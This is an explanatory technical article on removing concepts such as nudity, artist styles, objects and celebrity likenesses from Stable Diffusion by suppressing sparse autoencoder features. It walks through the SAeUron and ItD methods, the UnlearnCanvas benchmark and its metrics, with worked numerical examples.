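# Removing concepts from image diffusion models with sparse autoencoder features

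## What does it mean to remove a concept from an image generator, and what does a sparse autoencoder add?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. These models learn from huge collections of internet images, including unwanted content such as pornography, the styles of living painters, and the faces of real people. Concept unlearning, which many papers call concept erasure, means changing a model, or the way it generates pictures, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. The chosen concept is called the target concept, and the concepts the model should still be able to produce are called retained concepts.

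Since 2025, several research groups have tried to remove concepts from image generators with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few components. Many of these components match things people can name. To stop a model from drawing horses, one finds the components that are active when it draws them and reduces those components while the model generates an image. Judging whether this works requires knowing roughly where in the process the internal numbers arise.

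### From prompt to picture

Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of models with openly available weights. Its text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each. For example, "Bill Clinton" yields one vector for "Bill" and another for "Clinton" (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*). Together the vectors form the text embedding $E$.

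The picture itself begins as random noise. Stable Diffusion does not work on pixels directly but on a smaller grid of numbers, a compressed image that a separate decoder expands at the very end. A network known as the U-Net receives the current noisy grid $x_t$, the embedding $E$ and the number $t$ of the current timestep, and predicts which part of the grid is noise. The sampling procedure subtracts some of the predicted noise and feeds the cleaner grid back into the U-Net. For one common sampler, the step that Tian and colleagues give comes down to

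$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,\big(x_t - b_t\,U(x_t, E, t)\big) + s_t\,\eta$$

where $U(x_t, E, t)$ is the U-Net's prediction of the noise, $\eta$ is fresh random noise, and $a_t$, $b_t$ and $s_t$ are numbers fixed beforehand for each timestep, which set how much noise goes and how much comes back. The prompt enters the equation only through $E$. A typical run takes around 50 steps, with rough layout emerging early and fine detail late. Because the U-Net runs at every one of them, a change inside it acts on the same picture dozens of times over, and Tian and colleagues warn that even minor changes there can have unexpected results.

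The U-Net is named for its U shape, in which one series of blocks shrinks the grid and another enlarges it again. Some of these are cross-attention blocks, which use the text to update the image. Their input is a feature map, an array of $h \times w$ positions that each correspond to a patch of the image and have a vector of $d$ numbers. The block compares each patch's vector with the token vectors and adds a mixture of information from the tokens, weighted toward those that match best. A patch near the centre may draw mostly on "horse" and one at the edge mostly on "meadow". The vector at a single patch and the vector that a layer of the text encoder computes for a single token are both activations.

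One complication matters for any method that edits activations. At each timestep the sampler normally runs the U-Net twice, once with the prompt (the conditional pass) and once with an empty prompt (the unconditional pass). It then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}}), \qquad w > 1$$

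This makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. It also produces two sets of activations at each step, and editing either set affects the final image.

### What counts as removal

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, describe the aim as preventing a model from generating images when the prompt asks for an undesired concept. This defines removal by the model's outputs, whereas machine unlearning originally meant removing the influence of particular training records without retraining the model from scratch. That earlier work responded to privacy rules such as the right to be forgotten, where a request identifies the records to remove. A request to remove "Van Gogh style" doesn't identify any, and the pictures that taught the model the style are hard to locate in the training set.

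A painter may want her work removed from the training data, or she may want the model to stop imitating her style. Concept unlearning addresses only the imitation. Even if the model no longer generates images in her style, a good deal of its ability may still come from training on her paintings.

The most common reason to remove a concept is to block sexual content, which Stable Diffusion can produce when given suitable prompts. Another is copyright, which can involve an artist's style or a protected character. Tian and colleagues also remove the likenesses of celebrities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to a Commission statement reported in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated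 nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Developers can also use blunter methods. They can clean the dataset and retrain the model, but *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) describes this as costly and impractical at this scale. They can also filter finished images or steer sampling away from unsafe content, but Tian and colleagues object that such measures introduce new biases or fail against prompts written to evade them.

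*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) at one point describes erasure as ensuring that a model can no longer represent or generate a concept. Elsewhere it follows the usual convention, under which preventing generation is enough. A report that a method removed a concept can mean one of three things. It may mean only that ordinary prompts for the concept no longer produce it, which researchers can check with a batch of test images. It may mean that the concept stays away even when someone tries to bring it back, for instance with computer-optimised prompts, but this claim holds only for the attacks that someone has tried. Or it may mean that the information is gone from the model altogether. No method that leaves the weights unchanged can achieve this, because switching the method off restores the base model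 (the diffusion model before any unlearning).

### Where a method can intervene

Fine-tuning-based unlearning trains the model further with an objective that pushes its images away from the target concept, often with a second term that penalises damage to a sample of retained concepts. Closed-form editing also changes weights, but it calculates new values for matrices in the cross-attention blocks directly from an equation, without a training loop. Interventions during generation leave the base model's weights alone and alter the numbers passing through it, either in the text embedding or in the U-Net. Suppressing SAE features is one such intervention.

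Researchers do not always classify the methods the same way. SalUn finds the weights most sensitive to the target and updates only those. Cywiński and Deja classify it as fine-tuning, while Cassano and colleagues classify it as fine-tuning-free. Fine-tuning is the better label because SalUn changes weights by further training.

Cywiński and Deja argue that fine-tuning gives little insight into what has changed inside the model, and that it often masks a concept instead of fully removing it. The lack of insight is a fair reason to try SAEs. But an SAE intervention during generation also masks the concept by design, because it leaves all the weights that can draw the concept in place. An SAE can make the mask more exact and easier to interpret.

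### Sparse autoencoders

An activation is a list of numbers, each the output of one neuron. Removing a concept by switching off a single neuron seldom works, because single neurons tend to respond in several unrelated contexts, a property known as polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that a network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a pattern of values across many neurons, and different directions share neurons. Switching off one neuron therefore disturbs every concept that uses it.

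An SAE tries to recover the directions. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $d$ numbers and computes a longer list $\mathbf{z}$ of $n$ strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$$

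$W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are learned matrices, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $\mathbf{f}_i$ stands for the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder's half of the formula becomes a plain sum:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

Each direction $\mathbf{f}_i$, together with its strength $z_i$ on a given input, is an SAE feature. (Some papers call it a "latent" or "neuron".) The method weakens a feature by lowering its $z_i$ in this sum and leaving the other terms unchanged.

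The number of features $n$ is normally a multiple of $d$, and the multiple is the expansion factor. With activations of 1,000 numbers and an expansion factor of 16, an SAE has 16,000 features to choose from. To make it choose only a few, both Cywiński and Deja and Tian and colleagues use the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest values that the encoder computes for an activation and sets the rest to zero:

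$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

Cywiński and Deja relax the rule slightly during training. Their SAE keeps the $B \times k$ largest values across a batch of $B$ activations, so a busy patch can use more features than an empty one. They noticed that the centres of images then had more active features than the borders.

Training needs no labels. Every patch of every feature map is one example (in the text encoder, every token of every prompt), and the SAE adjusts its matrices to make the squared error small:

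$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 + \lambda\, D$$

The extra term $D$, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, deals with dead features, which have stopped activating on any input. It measures how well the strongest of these features could rebuild the activation, so that training keeps adjusting them. The objective doesn't include specific concepts such as horses or nudity. Researchers match features to concepts after training, and this step can fail even if training succeeds.

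The rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original, and the difference is the reconstruction residual, $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Discarding the residual slightly alters every patch, even when the method suppresses nothing. Adding it back after the edit protects the retained concepts but also restores whatever part of the target the SAE missed.

To illustrate the whole procedure, suppose an activation has three neurons, the SAE has four features and $k = 2$. (A real SAE would have far more features than neurons.) All offsets are zero. To score a feature, the encoder multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. The activation of one patch is $\mathbf{x} = (2.8,\ 4.6,\ 0.5)$.

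| Feature | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Meadow | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sketch style | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −2.36 | 0 |

The decoder adds five times the horse direction to twice the meadow direction and obtains (2.8, 4.6, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 0.5). Setting the horse's strength to zero suppresses it, and the decoder then returns (−1.2, 1.6, 0). Adding the residual back gives a new patch of (−1.2, 1.6, 0.5), which scores 0 for horse and still exactly 2.0 for meadow.

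Switching off the second neuron instead, the most active of the three, changes the patch to (2.8, 0, 0.5). This crude edit lowers the horse score only to 2.24, nearly half its original value, while the meadow score falls from 2.0 to −1.68, removing the meadow entirely.

In this example, the faint trace of sketch style did not make the top two and ended up in the residual. If sketch style had been the target, this patch would have had no active feature to suppress, and the trace would have remained. Instead of setting a feature's strength to zero, some methods multiply it by a negative number, called the negative multiplier. A multiplier of −1 changes the patch to (−5.2, −1.4, 0.5), which is twice as far from its starting point as zeroing would move it, and perhaps unlike anything the model computes in normal use. The example also uses perpendicular directions for horse and meadow, but real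 concepts overlap. Tian and colleagues point out that "nudity" and "person" both involve features of the human body, so suppressing everything that activates for one would harm the other.

An SAE gives researchers a way to target a concept inside the model. They can see where in a picture a feature is active before they change it, and they can use the same trained SAE for many concepts. But a feature that is reliably active when a picture contains horses may not be a good control for removing them. Cassano and colleagues argue that it often is not, so researchers need to measure how well the feature works for removal.

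### Measuring removal with UnlearnCanvas

The measurements come mostly from UnlearnCanvas, a dataset and benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built because earlier studies picked a handful of targets by hand and rarely checked whether removing them damaged other concepts. They took 20 photographs for each of 20 kinds of object and used a commercial image-editing service to convert every photograph into 60 artistic styles. The SAE studies by Cywiński and Deja and by Cassano and colleagues describe the benchmark as having 50 styles and 20 objects. Every image has a style label and an object label, so researchers can remove a style and then check the objects, or the reverse.

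Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on these images, so that it could draw all the styles and objects on request, and trained image classifiers (vision transformers) to recognise them. Methods compared on the benchmark thus start from the same base model and are scored by the same classifiers. The artificial styles make it easier to classify generated images reliably. A classifier the team fine-tuned on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, named the right style for 85.4% of real test images but for only 56.7% of images from a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on the same collection. On generated UnlearnCanvas images, the accuracy was 98%. However, this means the benchmark tests styles that are easy to tell apart, and a living painter's style may be much less distinct.

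Three percentages summarise a removal. Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images prompted for the target concept that the classifier does not recognise as the target. In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of images of other concepts of the same kind that it still recognises. Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the same share for concepts of the other kind. If someone removes the Cartoon style, generates 100 images from Cartoon prompts, and the classifier labels 6 of them as Cartoon, UA is 94%. If the classifier names the right style for 931 of 980 images in the 49 other styles, 20 for each, IRA is 95%. If the object classifier correctly identifies 970 of 1,000 images of the 20 objects, CRA is 97%.

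UA counts any picture in which the classifier fails to recognise the removed concept as a success, even if the picture is ruined. Zhang and colleagues found that after ESD, a widely used fine-tuning method, had removed an object, the pictures mostly lacked any clear object and resembled waves or foliage. The classifier labelled them "Sea" and "Trees", so most counted as successful removals. When the removed object was "Sea" itself, UA was low because the failed pictures still looked like the sea. A high UA therefore means little without the two retain accuracies, and all three are measured on ordinary prompts, so they don't show whether the removal withstands deliberate attempts to bring the concept back.

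To test whether a model still produces nudity, researchers commonly generate images from the 4,703 prompts in I2P (inappropriate image prompts) and run the images through NudeNet, which automatically detects exposed body parts. Cywiński and Deja count the detections for each body part that have a confidence of at least 0.6, so their totals depend on the detector and this cut-off as well as on the model.

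## How does SAeUron find and suppress a concept's features?

SAeUron, which Cywiński and Deja presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, inserts a trained SAE between two neighbouring blocks of the U-Net. At every timestep, it edits the activation of every patch as it passes between them. The harder work comes beforehand, in choosing where to put the SAE and finding the few features, out of 20,480, that belong to a concept such as horses or the Cartoon style.

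### Choosing the block

Earlier interpretability research had found that some cross-attention blocks matter more for style and others for objects. To find the best block for each, Cywiński and Deja disabled the blocks one at a time, replacing each with the identity function, which passes its input on unchanged. They looked at how badly this degraded the style or the object in the resulting images, and picked the block whose removal did the most damage.

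For objects this was a block called up.1.1, and for styles it was up.1.2. The names give the blocks' positions in the U-Net's code, where "up" is the half that enlarges the grid and numbering starts at zero. So up.1.1 is the second cross-attention block in the second group of that half, and up.1.2 is the third.

The result was much clearer for styles than for objects. Removing up.1.2 made the style almost disappear from the pictures. Objects looked worst when up.1.1 was removed, but they were still visible. Other parts of the U-Net evidently contribute to objects too, and an SAE placed after up.1.1 cannot edit what later blocks add. This may be one reason why objects needed far stronger settings than styles.

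### Training the two SAEs

Cywiński and Deja trained one SAE for each block. They generated images from 80 one-sentence prompts for each of the 20 UnlearnCanvas objects, adding "in {style} style" to cover the benchmark's styles. None of these prompts appears in the benchmark's test. They recorded the block's feature map at each of the 50 timesteps used to generate an image. Each of the map's 16 × 16 patches is one training example, so an image yields 50 × 256 = 12,800 examples.

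Earlier researchers trained a separate SAE for each timestep of a diffusion model. SAeUron uses a single SAE for all timesteps, so each feature keeps the same direction throughout generation, and one can track when it becomes active.

The SAE was trained only on activations from the conditional pass, but during generation it also processes activations from the unconditional pass.

| | Object SAE (up.1.1) | Style SAE (up.1.2) |
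|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Active features per patch ($k$) | 32 | 32 |
| Passes through the training data | 5 | 10 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.181 | 0.198 |
| Training time on one GPU | 27 h 40 min | 59 h 1 min |

An activation in these blocks has 1,280 numbers and the expansion factor is 16, so the autoencoder has 20,480 features. With $k = 32$, a patch uses about one feature in 640. Training rescales each feature's direction to length 1 after every step, so a feature with a strength of 0.8 adds a vector of length 0.8 to the activation.

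The unexplained variance is the squared size of the reconstruction residual as a fraction of the total variance of the activations:

$$\frac{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation. A value of 0.181 means that the SAE misses 18% of the variation between activations. That is more than it may sound, because the fraction uses squared lengths. The square root of 0.181 is 0.43, so the residual is typically 43% as long as the activation's distance from the average, and 44% for the style SAE.

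Training both SAEs took about 87 hours in total on a single NVIDIA RTX A5000, a workstation graphics card. This only has to be done once, since the same pair serves for all 20 objects and 50 styles. Training can also take much less time, as Cywiński and Deja still got good removal with style SAEs trained on only 100 to 1,000 images. They have released the main pair of SAEs for download, so others can skip this step.

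The researchers trained a separate SAE for nudity, because the benchmark's fine-tuned model and its training prompts are unrelated to nudity. They used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. They added the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman" so that the SAE would have examples of nude bodies to learn from.

### Scoring the features

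The next step is to find the features that belong to the target concept $c$. Cywiński and Deja run the model on a validation set of prompts and record how strong every feature is at every timestep. They divide the recordings into $D_c$, from images with the concept, and $D_{\neg c}$, from images without it. If $\mu(i, t, D)$ is the average strength of feature $i$ at timestep $t$ over a set $D$, the feature's share of all feature activity in that set is

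$$s_i(t, D) = \frac{\mu(i, t, D)}{\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\mu(j, t, D)}$$

where the tiny constant $\delta$ only prevents division by zero. The feature's importance score is its share when the concept is in the picture minus its share when the concept is absent:

$$\text{score}(i,t,c) = s_i(t, D_c) - s_i(t, D_{\neg c})$$

If the concept is dogs, a feature scores high when it is strong in pictures of dogs and weak in everything else.

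As an invented example, suppose the average strengths of all features add up to 25 on dog images and also on the other images. A feature for dogs' ears averages 0.5 on dog images and 0.05 on the others, so its score is 0.02 − 0.002 = 0.018. A feature for soft shadows averages 2.0 on dog images and 1.95 on the others, so its score is 0.08 − 0.078 = 0.002. The shadow feature is four times as strong as the ear feature on dog images, but its score is one-ninth as high because it is almost as strong on the other images.

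Before selecting features, the method excludes dead ones and those that are active more often than 99% of all features. A feature that is active in nearly every picture probably has a general function, and suppressing it would also affect images unrelated to the concept. The method then selects the $\tau_c$ remaining features with the highest scores, where $\tau_c$ can differ between concepts.

SAeUron selects features separately at each timestep, so "two features for dogs" means two at each step, and they can change as the picture develops. Cywiński and Deja found that features tend to be active either mostly in the early steps or in the middle and later ones. Most features score close to zero for any given concept, though more of them score high in the early steps. The validation runs and the UnlearnCanvas test both use 100 timesteps, and Cywiński and Deja report that an SAE trained on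 50 still works well at that length.

The validation prompts are better controlled for styles than for objects. Every style uses the same 20 prompts, with only the style's name changed. A cathedral, a bear or a goldfish therefore appears equally often with and without the target style, so its features cancel out in the subtraction. Each of the 20 objects, however, has its own 80 prompts. Jellyfish are usually in water, and few of the other objects are, so a feature for blue water could score highly for "Jellyfish" without representing the animal. The score measures only how closely a feature is associated with a concept, so showing that the feature represents the concept requires other evidence.

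### Checking what the selected features respond to

One check by Cywiński and Deja used a nearest-neighbour classifier. It compares the feature strengths of a new example with those of stored examples whose objects are known, finds the five most similar, and goes by their labels. They gave it 40 features, two for each of the 20 objects, and took the strengths from the unconditional pass, so that the word "dog" could not influence them directly. (The U-Net still receives the half-finished picture in this pass, and by then the prompt has already shaped it.)

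The classifier was highly accurate at most timesteps, whereas guessing would be right 5% of the time. With all 20,480 features, its accuracy rose as the picture became clearer. With 40 random features, it was still far better than guessing. The authors take this as a sign that the SAE has learned meaningful visual features in general. It also means that information about the object is spread over many features, so suppressing two chosen ones may leave much of it behind.

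They repeated the test for styles, and a single feature per style worked about as well as all the features. Style accuracy began to rise only around the 30th timestep, later than object accuracy did. Single features seem to match styles more closely than any they found for objects, which fits with how completely the style vanished when they disabled up.1.2.

Heatmaps address the jellyfish problem more directly by showing where in a picture a feature is active. They colour each patch according to the feature's strength there. In the published examples, the feature for the Bricks style is active on the brick pattern in the background and not on the object in front of it. The features for "Butterfly" are active on the butterfly in every style and not on the background. For dogs, the selected features often match a single body part, such as ears or paws. The early-timestep features cover areas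 with objects or backgrounds but are harder to interpret, and the authors say they need further study.

Cywiński and Deja also had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe some features. They showed it five images, plus copies with the active regions marked, and asked for one sentence about what those regions had in common. The descriptions matched the target concepts in the examples for rabbits, trees and waterfalls. Such examples help readers see what a feature does, but not how many of the selected features are this clear.

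Both checks show only where and when a feature is active. To find out whether it affects the picture, the authors ran the model with an empty prompt and added the selected style features to every patch:

$$\mathbf{x} \;\leftarrow\; \mathbf{x} + \gamma_c^{+} \sum_{i \in F_c} \mu(i,t,D_c)\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

Here $F_c$ is the set of selected features and $\gamma_c^{+}$ is a positive number that sets how much to add. Adding the features for Picasso, Abstractionism, Superstring, Pastel or Color Fantasy gave the pictures visible traits of that style. This is the best evidence of the three, because the feature caused the change and no prompt could have done so. However, the experiment covered only styles, not objects. Also, a feature that can add a style need not be the only thing that carries it, so the result doesn't guarantee that removing the feature will remove the style.

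### The suppression rule

During generation, the method looks at each selected feature in each patch. If the feature's strength $z_i$ is above its average over the whole validation set $D$, the method replaces it:

$$z_i' = \begin{cases} \gamma_c \;\mu(i,t,D_c)\; z_i & \text{if } i \in F_c \text{ and } z_i > \mu(i,t,D) \\[4pt] z_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The negative multiplier $\gamma_c$ is the second setting that can differ between concepts. The condition on $z_i$ prevents the method from changing a feature where it is only faintly active. For example, a patch of sky in a picture of a tower may weakly activate a dog feature, which doesn't need to be suppressed there.

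Dogs have two features per timestep and a multiplier of −20 in the published settings. Suppose one of them is the ear feature from the invented example, with an average of 0.5 on dog images. Since dogs make up one twentieth of the object prompts, its average over the whole set is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.07. On a patch that shows a dog's ear, the feature has a strength of 0.8. This is above 0.07, so the method changes it to

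$$-20 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = -8$$

For styles, Cywiński and Deja use one feature and a multiplier of −1 throughout. With the same averages and strength, a style feature would become −1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4.

| Strength before | After, dog settings (−20) | After, style settings (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.08 | −0.8 | −0.04 |
| 0.8 | −8 | −0.4 |
| 2.0 | −20 | −1.0 |

SAeUron describes its method as ablating or removing features, which suggests setting their strengths to 0, but both settings make the ear feature's strength negative. Because each direction has length 1, the activation moves by the same amount as the feature's strength changes. Switching the feature off moves the activation by 0.8. The style settings move it by 1.2, and the dog settings by 8.8, eleven times as far as switching it off. The decoder is trained only on strengths that are zero or positive, so a strength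 of −8 is outside its training range. Cassano and colleagues blame these negative strengths for much of the visible damage in SAeUron's pictures.

Setting a feature to zero may not be enough to remove an object, which would explain why SAeUron reverses the feature instead. Later blocks also help to draw the object, and other features carry part of it, so a method that edits a few features in one place may have to counteract the rest. Styles, which depend more heavily on one block and can be identified from one feature, need only a slight reversal.

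The rule multiplies the multiplier by the feature's average on concept images, although Cywiński and Deja call this normalising, which usually means dividing. With a multiplier of −20, the ear feature gets a factor of −10 (−20 × 0.5), while a feature with an average of 0.05 would get only −1. A multiplier of −30 for one object is therefore not necessarily a stronger intervention than −20 for another. The averages also change from step to step, so a fixed multiplier has a stronger effect at some steps than at others.

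The strength also jumps at the threshold, as the first two rows of the table show. A strength of 0.05 stays the same, but 0.08 becomes −0.8, so two neighbouring patches with almost the same activation can come out quite different.

How much the edit changes the picture also depends on which passes it applies to. SAeUron edits both the conditional and unconditional passes. Suppose, as a simplification, that an edit shifts both noise predictions by the same amount $\Delta$. The shifts cancel inside the brackets of the formula that combines the predictions, so the final prediction moves by $\Delta$. If the edit applied only to the conditional pass, the final prediction would move by $w\Delta$, where $w$ is commonly 7.5. Eval-Learn, a third-party package, includes its own version of SAeUron that edits only the conditional pass, so using the published multipliers with it could produce much stronger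 effects than the paper describes.

### Is the residual added back?

After the edit, the method can add the reconstruction residual $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ back to the decoded activation or leave it out:

$$\mathbf{x}'_{\text{with}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}' + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}} + \mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{i \in F_c}(z_i' - z_i)\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

$$\mathbf{x}'_{\text{without}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}' + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$$

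Cywiński and Deja write that they decode the changed features while "preserving the error term", which means adding the residual back. Their pseudocode doesn't quite match this. Its last step adds the difference between the original and the changed feature strengths, $\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}'$, to the decoded activation. That can't work as written, since the strengths form a list of 20,480 numbers and the activation has only 1,280. Running the difference through the decoder first would make the lengths match, but it would also cancel the edit exactly:

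$$W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}' + W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}') = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}$$

The most likely explanation is a notation error, with $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as the intended term. Eval-Learn's version of Cywiński and Deja's method also includes what its documentation calls a residual correction.

Cassano and colleagues present SAeUron differently. In their equations, the decoded activation replaces the original, with no residual. This looks deliberate, because they contrast it with another kind of edit that changes the original activation directly, and they call this the key difference between the two. The SAEs that Cywiński and Deja released don't show which equation SAeUron uses, since the same weights work with either. That depends on the code that runs the SAEs during the experiments.

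The choice matters most for pictures unrelated to the target. Suppose dogs have been suppressed, someone asks for a waterfall, and no dog feature exceeds its threshold. With the residual, every activation is unchanged, so the base model draws the same waterfall as before. The waterfall changes without the residual, because every patch loses 18% of the variance at up.1.1, at every timestep and in both passes.

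If Cassano and colleagues ran SAeUron without the residual, some of the damage they found may come from poor reconstruction rather than from the reversed features. This could also be one reason the two papers report quite different scores for SAeUron on objects.

Adding the residual back also has a drawback, since it can restore traces of the target, and research on language models suggests that such traces can matter. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tested methods for detecting whether a document had been part of a model's fine-tuning data. These detectors did worse when given only the SAE's reconstruction, but they recovered much of the lost signal from the residual. Little is known about what else a residual contains. An AI Safety Camp project described in *What is the functional role of SAE errors* trained simple classifiers on it to see whether it held logical combinations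 of other features, with inconclusive results. Nobody has shown how much of a horse or of a painter's style is in the residual of an image generator, but the residual holds a fifth of the variance, so it could be a good deal.

### Settings for each object

The same settings, one feature and a multiplier of −1, worked for all 50 styles. Each object needed its own settings, which Cywiński and Deja chose by trying different values on the validation set.

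| Multiplier | Objects, with the number of features per timestep |
|---|---|
| −5 | Frogs (5) |
| −10 | Birds (20) |
| −15 | Cats (1), Butterfly (3), Sandwiches (20), Jellyfish (25) |
| −20 | Dogs (2), Architectures (20), Flowers (20), Human (25), Towers (25) |
| −25 | Flame (3), Horses (25), Trees (30) |
| −30 | Fishes (2), Rabbits (4), Bears (10), Sea (15), Statues (20), Waterfalls (30) |

The number of features ranges from 1 for cats to 30 for trees and waterfalls. Seven of the objects need five or fewer, and six of those are animals, which have distinctive parts such as ears and paws. Scenery and buildings tend to need 15 or more, perhaps because a waterfall has no single part that sets it apart from other water and rock. But horses need 25 features and birds 20, while rabbits need only 4, and nothing about the animals explains the difference. The SAE learned its features without labels,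 so it could easily have represented cats with one clear feature and spread horses across many.

There is also no obvious trade-off between the number of features and the multiplier. Fishes have 2 features and waterfalls have 30, both with a multiplier of −30, while cats have a single feature at −15. The strength of suppression also depends on each feature's average activation, so these two settings alone reveal little about how strongly features must be suppressed to remove an object.

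Researchers disagree about how much the exact values matter. Cywiński and Deja varied both settings for cats, dogs and towers and report that a broad range gave similarly good results, except at the extremes. Cassano and colleagues say that having to search for a multiplier adds complexity and instability. In their example with horses, weak multipliers fail to remove the animal completely and strong ones ruin the picture. Both groups can be right, because Cywiński and Deja's test covered only three of the 20 objects, not including horses, which is too few to show that a wide range of values works for all of them.

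Once the settings are fixed, the method slows generation by only 1.92%, because it adds just two matrix multiplications per patch at one block, a small fraction of the U-Net's computation. An SAE of this size has about 52 million weights and takes up 0.2 GB. The search for settings, however, grows with the number of objects. According to Cassano and colleagues, it covers seven multipliers for each concept, and every candidate needs its own batch of generated images to check that the target is gone and the other concepts remain.

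## Where else in the generator can features be suppressed?

SAeUron edits the picture while the U-Net generates it, so it has to repeat the edit at every timestep. Tian and colleagues instead intervene at the text encoder, which runs only once per picture, before the first timestep. They point out that many methods for editing the U-Net mainly change the matrices that take in the text, so even those methods work largely on text information.

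### Suppressing features in the text encoder

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 is a stack of 12 transformer blocks, numbered 0 to 11. Each block outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each token. Interpret then Deactivate (ItD), the method of Tian and colleagues, inserts an SAE after block 8. This SAE has 524,288 features and represents each token with 64 of them. Narrower SAEs, with as few as 32,768 features, learned features that were active on more tokens, which made it harder to tell target prompts from others.

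The training data were 57,000 short texts: the names of 200 celebrities in 100 sentence templates each, the names of 200 artists in 35 templates each, and 30,000 COCO captions. Training took 56 minutes on one H100 data-centre graphics card.

To find a target's features, ItD runs its name through the text encoder and gives each feature the highest strength it reaches on any token of the name. The strongest features form the target's list. ItD makes a list in the same way for every concept in a retain set, and removes from the target's list anything that appears on one of the others:

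$$\hat{F}_{\text{target}} = F_{\text{target}} \setminus \bigcup_{C\,\in\,\text{retain set}} F_C$$

For celebrities, the retain set held 100 other celebrities and 1,000 COCO captions. A feature for "man" or "smiling" would appear on some of their feature lists and be excluded. ItD is stricter than SAeUron because a single appearance on a retained concept's list disqualifies a feature. SAeUron's score compares averages, so a feature that is moderately active elsewhere can still rank high. ItD can remove several targets at once by combining their lists, without further training.

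ItD multiplies the strength of each selected feature by a factor $\gamma$. A value of −2 was enough for celebrities and artists, while nudity needed −4. The decoder then rebuilds the activation without the residual. Because this would also change the activations for unrelated prompts, ItD first tests whether the prompt contains a target.

The test uses the distance between the original activation and the edited reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}'$. From the definitions of the edit and the residual $\mathbf{r}$, the difference is

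$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}' = \mathbf{r} + (1-\gamma)\sum_{i\,\in\,\hat{F}_{\text{target}}} z_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

If no selected feature is active, only the residual remains. Suppose the residual has a squared length of 4, and the word "Clinton" activates one selected feature with a strength of 5, at right angles to the residual. With $\gamma = 0$ the squared error is 4 + 25 = 29. With $\gamma = -2$ it is 4 + 9 × 25 = 229, which makes the two kinds of prompt much easier to separate with a threshold. The published equation for the test is unclear about which side of the threshold counts as the target, but by this arithmetic it must be the high side.

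If the error is above the threshold, ItD passes the edited activation to the remaining blocks. Otherwise it passes the original activation, and the base model generates the same image as it would without ItD. Tian and colleagues call the SAE a zero-shot classifier because it is not trained on labelled examples of target and non-target prompts.

### How well ItD works on ordinary prompts

The main experiment removed 50 celebrities at once and generated pictures from five prompt templates, such as "A portrait of" followed by the name. A celebrity detector recognised none of the 50 afterwards. It still recognised 89.1% of the pictures of 100 retained celebrities, and these pictures didn't differ measurably from the base model's.

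The result for retained celebrities is less impressive than it looks, because the SAE was trained on those 100 names. They also served as the retain set, so the method had already excluded their features from the edit. A fairer evaluation took 10,000 user-written prompts from DiffusionDB, none of which were used to train this SAE. Tian and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures and is 0 for identical sets. ItD scored 0.91, and the next best method, CPE, which trains a small extra module for each target, scored 4.18. With multipliers below −2 and a threshold low enough to catch every target, the test for targets classified more than 95% of the DiffusionDB prompts as normal, so up to one in 20 would receive an edit it may not need.

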